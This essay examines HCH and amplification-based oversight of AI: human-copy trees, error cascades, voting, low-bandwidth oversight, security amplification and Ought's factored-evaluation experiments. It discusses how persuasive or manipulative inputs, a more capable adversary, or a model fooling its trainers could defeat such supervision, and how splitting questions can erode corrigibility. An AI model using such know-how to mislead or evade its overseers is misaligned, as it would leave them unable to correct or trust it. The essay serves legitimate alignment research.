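Copies of one person would avoid some of the troubles of real organisations. They would have no reason to fight over budgets or hide a mistake to protect a promotion. Wentworth raised the possibility that managers also hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence. Copies would have nothing to gain from influence, so they would avoid this problem too. But he doubted that all such behaviour would disappear, because people tend to play down evidence against their own answers out of habit, even when they gain nothing by it. He also worried that persuasive but false messages could spread up the tree even though everyone in it meant well.

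Misunderstandings would be rarer among copies, but they would not vanish. Catherine Cramton, a management researcher, studied thirteen teams whose members worked in different places. Her abstract, which appears in Michael Bernstein's lecture slides *Crowdsourcing*, lists five ways the teams failed to establish shared knowledge. For example, members failed to pass on and remember information about one another's circumstances, and had trouble conveying which facts were important. Copies of one person would be better at conveying importance, because they use words the same way and find the same things important, but they would still know different things about the task. Before anyone ran Ought's relay experiment, Shah, who was optimistic about HCH, wrote that explaining a problem is hard even between two copies of himself if one knows the answer and the other doesn't.

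Free labour helps with any failure that people can fix by spending more time. One commenter suggested that the root should pass a hard question whole to a scientific community of copies, who would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching errors. Wentworth replied that this doesn't help a person who lacks the knowledge to tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud. She also can't tell which of her copies would be good at spotting frauds, and neither can they. She can't find out by watching the community at work, because if it overlooks a question that she hasn't thought of, everything will look fine to her.

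The commenter thought that replacing the single person with a carefully chosen team would produce the necessary safeguards within a couple of weeks. That may be true, and real organisations can't disprove it, since none has had identical staff and unlimited hours. But the two advantages Wei Dai identified would barely help the business owner in Wentworth's example. A thousand copies of her would all want the same contract and could together spend as long as they liked on it, but none would know any law unless they could somehow learn it 15 minutes at a time.

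## Can many short efforts add up to an understanding that no single worker has?

After a year of studying calculus, a person can do things she couldn't do before, because she has learned new ways to think. Each copy in an HCH tree starts with what Hugh already knows and works for only 15 minutes, or perhaps a day, before writing an answer. The next copy starts from the same place. So nobody in the tree ever learns calculus, forms a new concept or develops an expert's sense of which approach will work. If a question needs someone who has done one of these things, adding more people won't help.

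In the comments on the original HCH post, cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has 1.1 billion people, who together work for about three million years. Scientists took about 250 years to get from inventing calculus to general relativity, so the tree has enough labour. But cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what the people at each level would do all day, which nobody in the thread answered.

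An optimist about this tree could be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the tree as a whole would understand general relativity although no one in it does. A weaker claim is that it would reach a physicist's answers by a slower route, with every step written down. The weakest is that it could check a physicist's answer if given one.

### One-day workers who have to invent something

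Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sharpened the objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of a smart person who starts out knowing only arithmetic and lives for one day, which is just long enough to understand algebra. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes, without writing out the enormous full table of them.

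Yudkowsky chose this example because everyday comparisons do little to explain it. Someone can get an idea of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but no obvious comparison explains Hessian-free optimization well enough for a person without calculus to use it in a design. Even if there were one, that person would be unlikely to think of it.

Yudkowsky did see one way for the copies to succeed. They could act as the parts of a computer, each changing a symbol according to a rule, and the computer could run an AI that invents the method. He compared such workers to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. He also recalled the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which an English speaker in a room produces sensible Chinese by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Yudkowsky accepted that the room can understand Chinese although the person doesn't,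 but said that the person then can't use the room to order the food he likes.

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a tree could understand something that no one in it does, but he thinks this would defeat the purpose of building the tree out of people. If nobody in the tree understands Hessian-free optimization, nobody can tell whether the tree is using it for good or for harm, so the workers' good intentions have no effect on the result.

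Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system is safe because its parts are. In his view, a system goes wrong when some process inside it searches hard for the wrong thing. He hoped to combine people in ways that add capability without adding such a process. He thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He believed the dispute was about whether thinking can be split, and that experiments could settle it.

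A commenter who shared this optimism expected good demonstrations within one or two years, though some parts of very hard tasks would have to remain as stubs. When someone asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, the commenter replied that they probably had not. Progress on some easier physics questions had been reasonable, but much slower than hoped.

### Ten minutes or a week?

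Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought the length of each person's turn was decisive. They found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. But they thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, even though the turns would total almost 1.7 million hours. Each scientist needs time to absorb what others have already found. If that takes a day or two, most of a week is left for new work, but a scientist with ten minutes has no time for any, as some players in Ought's relay experiment discovered. Such scientists could make progress only as "human transistors", carrying out steps of a computation that none of them can follow.

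The reply was that nobody has to absorb a whole theory. If a theory consists of two constraints, one person can handle the first, another can handle the second, and a third can combine their reports about a particular case. On this view, people can divide among themselves anything they can express in formal terms, including calculus, and intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions they could also reach by following the formal rules.

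This seems right for using calculus. To find the derivative of *x*² sin *x*, someone can look up the product rule, give *x*² to one copy and sin *x* to another, and combine their answers into 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*. Neither copy needs to know what a derivative is. But the copies rely on rules written by someone who already understood the subject, and Yudkowsky's workers have no such rules.

The same defender suggested replacing a flash of insight with a search, in which some copies propose many solutions and others test each one. Blind search is hopeless for most questions, so the proposals would have to come from people with some intuition for the subject. The tests would also have to reject wrong proposals that look convincing, and a larger search produces more of these.

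### Ramanujan

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and people who met him described his sudden flashes of insight. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether written steps could replace such insight. One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where the house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to the right. The task is to find *n* and *x*, given that *n* is between 50 and 500.

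Ramanujan responded with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem. He asked himself which one, and it came to him.

The two totals are equal when

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

Writing *a* for 2*n* + 1 and *b* for 2*x* turns this into

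*a*² − 2*b*² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting the fraction off after each step gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a solution *a*/*b*. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

A tree of people who had never heard of Pell's equation could also find this answer. The root could give each of the 451 possible street lengths *n* to a different copy, who would check whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a square number. If the tree tried shorter streets too, it would find 1, 8, 49 and 288. Someone might then notice that each length from 49 on is six times the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 2 (49 = 6 × 8 − 1 + 2 and 288 = 6 × 49 − 8 + 2). The same rule produces every longer street.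 The tree would get to much of what Ramanujan saw, but more slowly, and nobody in it would know why the rule works or how it relates to the square root of 2.

Checking the answer is easier still, since the house numbers on each side of 204 add up to 20,706. Zhu thought explicit reasoning could verify Ramanujan's results, because later mathematicians had proved most of them, but he doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. But the people who verified these results were trained mathematicians, such as Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks. Their proofs show that experts can check an expert's work in steps, but they don't show that novices could do it in 15 minutes each.

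One commenter thought the stories about Ramanujan were exaggerated, because an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute, and mathematicians commonly associate that equation with continued fractions. In another famous story, G. H. Hardy mentions that his taxi had the dull number 1729, and Ramanujan replies that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Berndt, Ramanujan was recalling a fact he had written in a notebook before he came to Cambridge.

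This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it does little to strengthen the case for the tree. The commenter attributed the speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours a mathematician spends on one area, and no copy gets those hours. Zhu's doubt also covered other mathematicians' reasoning, so it doesn't depend on Ramanujan having been unique.

### Universality

Christiano uses the notion of universality to try to specify what the tree must match. A tree that supervises a computer program and can examine it "epistemically dominates" the program if, roughly, the tree knows everything useful that the program knows. The tree is universal if this holds for every program it might have to supervise. Christiano called this ascription universality because somebody has to decide which beliefs to ascribe to a program.

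For example, an AI system might recommend a design for a flood barrier after learning from thousands of soil samples that the ground on one bank is weak. If the people in a tree only checked the system's stated argument, they could find every step correct and still miss this. The people in a universal tree would collectively know about the weak ground, but they wouldn't have to think as the system does, and none of them would have to understand the design as an engineer would. Universality therefore requires more than the ability to check an answer but less than an expert's understanding.

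The number of calls also has to stay manageable. Christiano assumed that a tree with a budget of *k* × *N* calls dominates anything that a tree with a budget of *N* could simulate, for some fairly small *k*. If *k* is 10, a program that a tree could simulate with 1,000 calls needs a supervising tree with 10,000. A commenter on Zhu's post thought that the tree would have to take a Ramanujan-like program apart, work out why it succeeds and then reproduce its reasoning. This could require new mathematical theory, so the number of calls needed might grow much faster than *N*. If it grew with the square of *N*, the supervising tree in this example would need a million calls.

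Another, less ambitious suggestion was to have the tree flag as a problem anything it can't understand within its budget. People would be safer with such a supervisor, but it would reject correct work it couldn't understand, such as Ramanujan's, along with fraudulent work.

Language models raise the same difficulty. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed that people practise on models that have more knowledge of a subject than their trainers do. Her example was to get GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to give the best health advice it could. Commenting on her draft, Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the model it was or how to make the model apply it. Some readers wanted Cotra to concentrate on knowing everything the model has learned, which is close to universality, but she wasn't convinced this was the right approach.

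Cotra also suggested having less capable people train a model to the standard of more capable people. Yudkowsky found this interesting because the more capable people could discover whether the model had merely fooled its trainers. He added that this check would work only if people didn't try it too often or with too capable a model. If the less capable people worked as a tree, the experiment would test quite directly whether short efforts can make up for missing expertise.

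### Is ordinary thinking already split into small steps?

Rafael Harth pointed out that a person who thinks for a long time also works in small steps. Most people can't multiply 12 by 17 in one go. They start with an easier problem, 10 × 17, then work out 2 × 17 and add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks herself what the friend's hobbies are, or what the friend has complained about lately. If understanding always grows out of such questions, insight isn't a separate ingredient that a tree of workers must lack.

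Harth nevertheless concluded that HCH would probably not be superintelligent, because a lone thinker's steps depend on one another. She can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer helps her ask a better question. A person with an hour can do this only a few times. As a rough model, Harth supposed that each answer increases her progress by a fixed fraction *c*, so that after *t* questions she has

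(1 + *c*)^*t*

times what she started with. Suppose that a person in the tree gains 10% from each answer and has time for 30 questions. She ends up with about 17 times her initial progress. A lone thinker who spends ten seconds on each question might gain only a thousandth as much from it, or 0.01%. She needs almost 30,000 questions to catch up, which takes about two weeks of full-time work. After seven weeks and 100,000 questions, she has 22,000 times what she started with.

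These numbers are invented, and Harth stressed that real progress is much less regular. The model also leaves out an obvious remedy: the person in the tree could write down her progress and ask another copy of herself to continue. But writing and reading such notes can use up most of a turn, as it sometimes did in Relay, and she may leave out the one idea that matters. Some skills also come only from seeing many examples, and nobody can pass on those skills in a note.

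Harth thought that a worker who asked another copy which question to ask next would be giving it a task about as hard as solving the problem. The first posts in his own series of essays answered the wrong questions, and he realised this only because he had written them. When he got stuck, he usually needed a different way of looking at the problem rather than the answer to a subproblem.

He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%. His estimate is based mostly on introspection, but unlike most claims in this debate, it is about a specific experiment.

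### Why not give each person more time?

The simplest answer to all of this is to give each copy much more time (*t*). Yudkowsky agreed that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, each person could work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a month. Christiano's artificial tasks needed up to 24,000 examples each, which would take about 2,000 years of work at a month per example, or 66 years at a day per example.

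Longer turns also make the reasoning hard to inspect, because a person who thinks for a month keeps most of it in her head. Short turns were meant to solve this problem.

### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

More reading would help people as much as more time, but the objection to more reading is about security. In Christiano's scheme, the system learns from the judgement of a person called the overseer. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, noticed that discussions of the scheme mixed up two kinds of overseer.

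A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a limited set and must use pointers to pass on everything else unread. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10^30 would probably be unsafe. Saunders estimated that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English.

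The limit is so strict because some texts, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail, might corrupt whoever reads them. Every copy of Hugh would have the same weakness, and a copy that succumbed could send the text on to others. With 10^8 possible inputs, people could in principle look at every one and write down what Hugh should do. At a minute each, this would take a thousand full-time workers about a year. The resulting table of inputs and responses could then replace Hugh. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a large arrangement of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

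Wei Dai worried that this leaves out much of what people know, because they can't put it into words and use it only when they see the whole of something. A translator who reads a full paragraph picks the right word without knowing how. If she sees only a few words at a time, she can't use most of her skill, and nobody can write it into the table because she can't explain it. Wei Dai concluded that a low-bandwidth system wouldn't reason like a human at all. As Saunders put it, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that.

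Christiano accepted that the system would lose some skills in this way, including part of the translator's. He thought it could still use outside human translators if it knew how to do so safely. He also thought a tree could rebuild some skills from explicit steps, and he tried this with a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One player claims that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed an honest player could win quite easily. But the honest player had already recognised the cat, and a tree of people who each see a few pixels would first have to find out that the ears were worth asking about.

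The loss may affect safety as well as skill. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of Christiano's approach, awarded $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion, which included points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. A corrigible system leaves people in control and lets them correct it. Saunders gave an example of how splitting a question can destroy corrigibility. Someone could split the question of what the user wants the system to do into what the user's values are and which action is best according to those values. Both subquestions look harmless, but together they make the system pursue its own approximate picture of the user's values, which may be wrong. Someone who receives only the second subquestion has no reason to check with the user, as a person who saw the whole request might.

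Saunders warned against assuming that a single system can have the advantages of both kinds of oversight. High-bandwidth oversight seems plausible because we can picture a sensible person with a day to think, but the security argument applies to a person who sees about a dozen words. After separating the two kinds, he was more nervous about whether the approach would work.

The experiments with people provide little evidence about the stricter kind of decomposition. Even the 400-character limit that Ought came to prefer in Mosaic allows about 70 words, nearly twice the size that Christiano thought was probably unsafe. A failed experiment can still count against the stricter kind, because if people can't split a task into pages, they can't split it into phrases either. If they can split it into pages, someone still has to find out whether each page can be split further.

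## Do mistakes grow as answers pass up the tree?

If people give a bad answer 1% of the time, and the person above them needs ten of their answers to be right, her own answer will be wrong almost 10% of the time, even if she makes no mistakes herself. Christiano gave this example in October 2016 to show that combining people in a naive way makes them less reliable. A second level of ten raises the failure rate to 63%. With a third level, 1,000 answers have to be right, and the chance that they all are is

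0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or 0.004%.

A real tree could do better, because many mistakes are harmless or easy to spot. If someone reading the flood-barrier report returns 48 metres instead of 4.8, the person above them will probably notice. But a single mistake in the wrong place can still make the final answer wrong, as with the faulty line of code that 41 programmers left uncorrected.

### Voting

The obvious remedy is to give each question to several people and take the majority answer. If five people are each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong. The chance of this is

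10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

There is then about a 99% chance that all 1,000 majorities are right and the tree succeeds, but the tree needs five times as many answers.

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) gives the classical result that, in a choice between two options, the probability that a majority vote is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. The theorem requires that each voter is right more than half the time and that their errors are independent.

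Copies of Hugh don't make independent errors, because they share all his mistaken beliefs. If he has always misunderstood a technical term in the report, his copies will all vote for the same wrong meaning.

Even rare blind spots make a large difference. The table shows how often all 1,000 answers are right if each person is right 99% of the time. In the last column, all copies get the same one question in 1,000 wrong, and their other errors are independent.

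| Voters per question | All errors independent | One question in 1,000 fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 36.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36.8% |

Voting can't correct mistakes that all the copies share, so the error rate on each question stays at 0.1% or higher, and a tree with 1,000 nodes succeeds at most 0.999^1000 = 36.8% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, the copies could share blind spots on no more than about one question in 100,000. In a tree with 10,000 nodes, a shared blind spot on one question in 1,000 would reduce the chance of success to about 0.005%, however many copies vote.

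*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* reached a similar conclusion about computer programs that play the board game Go. In its model, each program has a fixed bias and votes with some randomness. Adding copies of one program averages out the randomness but leaves the bias, so the team keeps making a significant number of mistakes. A team of programs with different biases approaches perfection as it grows.

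A commenter on Wentworth's essay about HCH suggested making Hugh a small team, for example Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wei Dai, and using different people at different levels of the tree. This would probably remove some blind spots, although four people who read and discuss the same work will still share many.

Some errors would remain even if the voters had nothing in common. Five strangers who read only page 41 of the flood-barrier report would all return 4.8 metres, because the note about the faulty gauge is on page 260. The person above them would see five identical answers and feel reassured, whereas disagreement, which was common among Ought's judges, would at least have shown her that the answer was uncertain.

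Voting can also make errors more likely. If each copy has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano wanted a procedure, which he called reliability amplification, that turns a person who usually works well into a group that works well much more reliably. In his simplified model, an adversary takes the place of a trustworthy person with a small probability ε. Three people discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each then says which proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

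If ε is 1%, all three people are trustworthy 97% of the time. Two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and Christiano was willing to write those cases off. In the remaining 2.9% of cases, exactly one is bad. If the other two can't recognise the bad proposal and the group picks at random, the overall failure rate stays at about 1%. If they reject it nine times out of ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

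Engineers protect computers from faults by running a calculation three times and comparing the results. This works because a calculation has only one correct result, whereas a question may have many good answers. Christiano imagined each person picking at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If people with different good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no form of voting can single out the bad answer or bring the failure rate below 1%.

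A series of decisions is even harder. Suppose A recommends strengthening the east bank first because she has a plan for the next ten steps, and the group agrees. If A fails at step four, B and C can't carry on, because they were never following her plan. The three would have needed a joint plan that any two of them could continue.

The discussion also takes time away from thinking about the question, which is a serious drawback if people have only 15 minutes. And the scheme assumes that the three are about equally capable. A much more capable adversary could get the others to approve a proposal whose flaw is too subtle for them to see.

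Christiano hoped to alternate this procedure with splitting. Splitting makes the group more capable but less reliable, and voting does the reverse. The two together make progress only if people are reliable enough to begin with. Suppose that splitting makes each answer depend on ten others, and that a vote of three fails only when at least two of the three are bad. If people start with an error rate of 1%, splitting raises it to 9.6% and voting lowers it to 2.6%, which is still worse than where they started. If they start at 0.1%, splitting raises it to 1% and voting lowers it to 0.03%. The break-even point is about one error in 300 answers.

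That example assumes that two trustworthy people always recognise each other's good answers, which Christiano considered the best case. He thought it more likely that voting would reduce errors by some constant factor, so each cycle would help only if voting reduced errors by more than splitting increased them. He found it quite plausible that a suitable combination of splitting and voting exists, but wrote that without one, "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem" for attempts to build a strong system out of weak ones.

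### Security amplification

A commenter pointed out that every question in Christiano's model has the same small chance of failure. If some inputs mislead Hugh almost every time, asking three copies of him will make the failure more certain. A second proposal, security amplification, addresses these inputs. It aims to turn a person they can mislead or corrupt into a group that is harder to mislead.

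Christiano's approach is low-bandwidth oversight, in which no copy sees more than a few words of a text. A manipulative 2,000-word essay that works by building up an argument can't have its usual effect on a person who reads only ten words of it.

Having people read so little takes away some of their skills, and it also creates a new source of error, because someone has to write instructions for breaking up the essay and combining the judgements about its parts. A participant in the discussion of this scheme compared that work to programming, where it is easy to make mistakes. For example, if the instructions are to check each sentence and accept the essay when every sentence is true, the tree will accept a list of true sentences that don't support the conclusion. The essay's author then gets the answer they wanted without fooling anyone.

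### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits of voting on a task made up of very small steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Someone who made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would make more than a thousand mistakes.

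The researchers had a language model make each move in a separate call. Every call received the previous move, the position of all 20 disks and the same procedure. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

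For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, while requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

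This took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a puzzle ten times as long would still need a lead of only three. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time, because more expensive models weren't accurate enough on single moves to justify their price. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars.

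The low cost depends on the small steps. Two votes count as the same only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By the researchers' formula, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one, with the same error rate, would make the task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Some errors were correlated even in this uniform task. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Such answers tended to come from confused reasoning, and discarding them removed some of the shared errors.

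One move still needed 18 votes. The input listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in several answers the model treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one. Two of the wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them separately. This presumably made it easier for the correct answer to win. In a yes-or-no vote, the system would have counted the wrong answers together.

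The experiment shows that voting can keep errors low over a very large number of steps when someone supplies the correct way to split the task. Each call also had all the information it needed, because the last move and the position of the disks determine the next move. Nobody had to choose a subquestion or guess what another worker needed to know. Meyerson and colleagues designed it this way to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. Cognizant, the company where most of them work, describes the result in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan".

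They also made a first attempt at the missing part in a test on multiplication, where some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to HCH, but people worked out good ways to split a multiplication centuries ago, and the model had probably seen them many times.

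Voting on how to judge a flood barrier would be harder, because two sensible plans might have no subquestions in common. The researchers listed inexact matches between ideas as an open problem, much like Christiano's problem of the 99 good answers. Their method also requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one, which may not be true when a wrong answer is very persuasive.

### Messages that people repeat

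Wentworth asked what happens when people in a tree decide which messages to pass on. In his example, someone far down the tree ignores her question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument. If the argument is convincing enough, the person above repeats it in his own answer, and so does the next person. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and people would often have to choose between them. The messages that reach the top would be the ones people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

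A rough calculation shows why the size of the tree matters. Suppose every person asks five subquestions and one person in a million produces a misleading message of this kind. Twenty steps below the root, there are about 95 trillion people, who produce about 95 million such messages. For a message to reach the root, 19 people in a row have to repeat it. If each of them does so with a probability of 10%, almost certainly no message reaches the root. If the probability is 50%, about 180 do.

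Each level has five times as many people as the one above it, so deeper levels add more and more to what reaches the root if each person passes a message on with a probability above one in five, and less and less if the probability is lower. Small differences in appeal also build up. A message that people repeat 60% of the time is 32 times as likely to get past 19 people as one that they repeat 50% of the time. These numbers leave out competition between messages, which would favour the most convincing ones even more.

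Wentworth expected people to play down evidence against their own answers out of habit. Even if nobody is dishonest, this would make those answers more convincing and more likely to be passed up the tree. He also thought people would tend to blame a wrong answer on someone else's subquestion, and that those who did so successfully would have more influence on the result.

Voting among copies gives little protection here. If an argument works on Hugh because of some weakness in how he thinks, it will probably work on all five Hughs who vote on it.

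### Spending most of the effort on checks

One commenter proposed that 90% or even 99% of the work in the tree should go into tasks other than answering the question. Some copies would design better incentives, others would examine how their colleagues reached their answers, and others would train people to reason more carefully. Few human projects could afford so many extra workers, but in HCH they are free. In the calculation above, checks that cut the chance of repeating a misleading message from 50% to 10% would solve the problem.

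Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all this work itself. He thought designing good incentives and inspecting other people's reasoning were at least as hard as making AI safe. The checkers are also copies of Hugh, so they help only if looking for a misleading message makes Hugh better at spotting one. That seems likely for crude messages but much less likely for the best of 95 million.

He raised a related problem about the question at the top. If the root's message fails to convey what she wants, every copy below may work carefully on the wrong thing, and voting among them will not reveal the mistake. Another defender of HCH replied that copies could hold pointers to the questions above them and ask at every step about possible misunderstandings. Wentworth said that people in software companies often build the wrong thing even after the boss explains the whole problem.

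The same defender had answered several objections by saying that the people in the tree could take some precaution. Wentworth thought these answers implied a long, unwritten list of precautions, and he wanted to see the list before relying on the scheme. If the root starts by asking her copies what to watch out for, they may have to ask their own copies, and it isn't clear why anyone at the end of this chain would produce a complete list.

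The defender said that no one could write the full list, and that this was the reason for using people. If designers could specify every precaution in advance, they probably wouldn't need a human in the system. He trusted a carefully chosen team to find what was missing. He agreed that more certainty would be better, but doubted that anyone who relies on human judgement can honestly claim it.

### Frequent contact with experiment

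Another suggestion was to put the people in a laboratory and restrict them to questions where they could test many of the subquestions. Its author thought that HCH was vulnerable to persuasive falsehoods mainly because its members rarely check anything against the world. Unlike another vote, an experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on what Hugh finds convincing. If someone measured an old flood mark on a church wall and got 5.3 metres, the people in the tree would have a reason to doubt the 4.8 metres on page 41, even if every copy of Hugh had accepted it.

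Wentworth largely agreed, saying he would be a lot more optimistic about a group of his own copies if they could run experiments. He expected copies who couldn't to spend a huge part of their effort staying in touch with reality. But he did not think the lack of experiments would doom them, because people already have far more evidence from ordinary life than any experiment has provided. He guessed that persuasive falsehoods would not cripple this group, since his copies would be watching for them, but he was not confident. He was picturing a society of small teams and open forums, not a tree.

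He was much more pessimistic about groups made up of most other people. He thought the spread of catchy ideas already does significant damage to our civilization, even though it has plenty of laboratories. He also expected people who could run experiments to avoid, by reflex, the tests most likely to prove them wrong. Someone would therefore have to make sure that people in the tree ran those tests. For many subquestions, such as whether the barrier will still be high enough in 80 years, nobody can run the decisive test in time.

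## Is checking an answer easier to split than producing one?

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which people produce answers piece by piece, to factored evaluation, in which they check answers piece by piece. A participant who might previously have had to list all the nouns in a sentence would now choose the better of two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat".

Ought gave four reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, nobody needs to split the work of answering it into small pieces. The same is true if an AI system can already produce good answers and people can judge them.

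Evaluation is also often easier than generation. Ought's example was a Sudoku, which is much easier to check than to solve. Checking is easier to split, too, because a different person could check each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes without seeing the others. Someone who saw only one row of an unsolved puzzle could rarely fill in that row.

Ought's third reason was the size of the trees in its earlier experiments. It could shrink them only by letting oracles answer for whole branches. An adversary could then choose which branches to expand, and would win by finding a case where splitting failed. This setup, in which one person supplies answers and another looks for the weak one, is already close to factored evaluation.

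The last reason concerned training. A record of people splitting a task gives an AI system examples to imitate, but if the system can't imitate them exactly, its training also has to indicate which mistakes are worse. If the right answer is 4.8 metres, the record doesn't show that 4.7 is a better answer than 48. A judge who compares two answers provides that information directly.

The Sudoku is an easy case because everyone knows all the rules a solution must satisfy. Nobody has a complete list of rules for checking the verdict that a city should build a flood barrier, and checking it may require understanding most of the report behind it. Ought claimed only that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one in many cases.

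### A judge who can read 650 characters

Ought tested factored evaluation on album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave her an honest answer, and the other tried to trick her with a plausible wrong one. The experts could argue as they liked, but could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from.

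The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. If she asked whether the reviewer preferred the band's previous album, and one expert said yes and the other no, a different judge had to decide which expert to believe. That judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges. Judges at the bottom of the tree had to choose without asking anything.

Later that year, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. It had set up the experiment as a game, expecting participants to discover good strategies as they tried to win. They found some useful tactics, but many suited only Pitchfork reviews or the game's particular rules. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

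Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge should always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between their answers, and then follow it. This uses the experts' greater knowledge, but the malicious expert can also recommend a procedure, so someone has to judge between the two recommendations. Another participant proposed asking the experts for a complete argument in a standard format at the start. Ought thought none of the strategies was sufficient by itself.

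The trees also became too large again. In one, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments arising from 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict at the root. This growth is to be expected if judges ask all six questions they are allowed, because a tree with three levels below the root then needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges.

Ought therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. In the example with three levels below the root, this reduces the number of judges from 259 to four. If the malicious expert's case depends on six answers and only one is false, the honest expert can accept the other five and dispute the false one, provided he knows which one it is.

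### Debate follows one path

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018, also examines a single path. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human who knows less than they do picks the winner. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the human can judge it directly.

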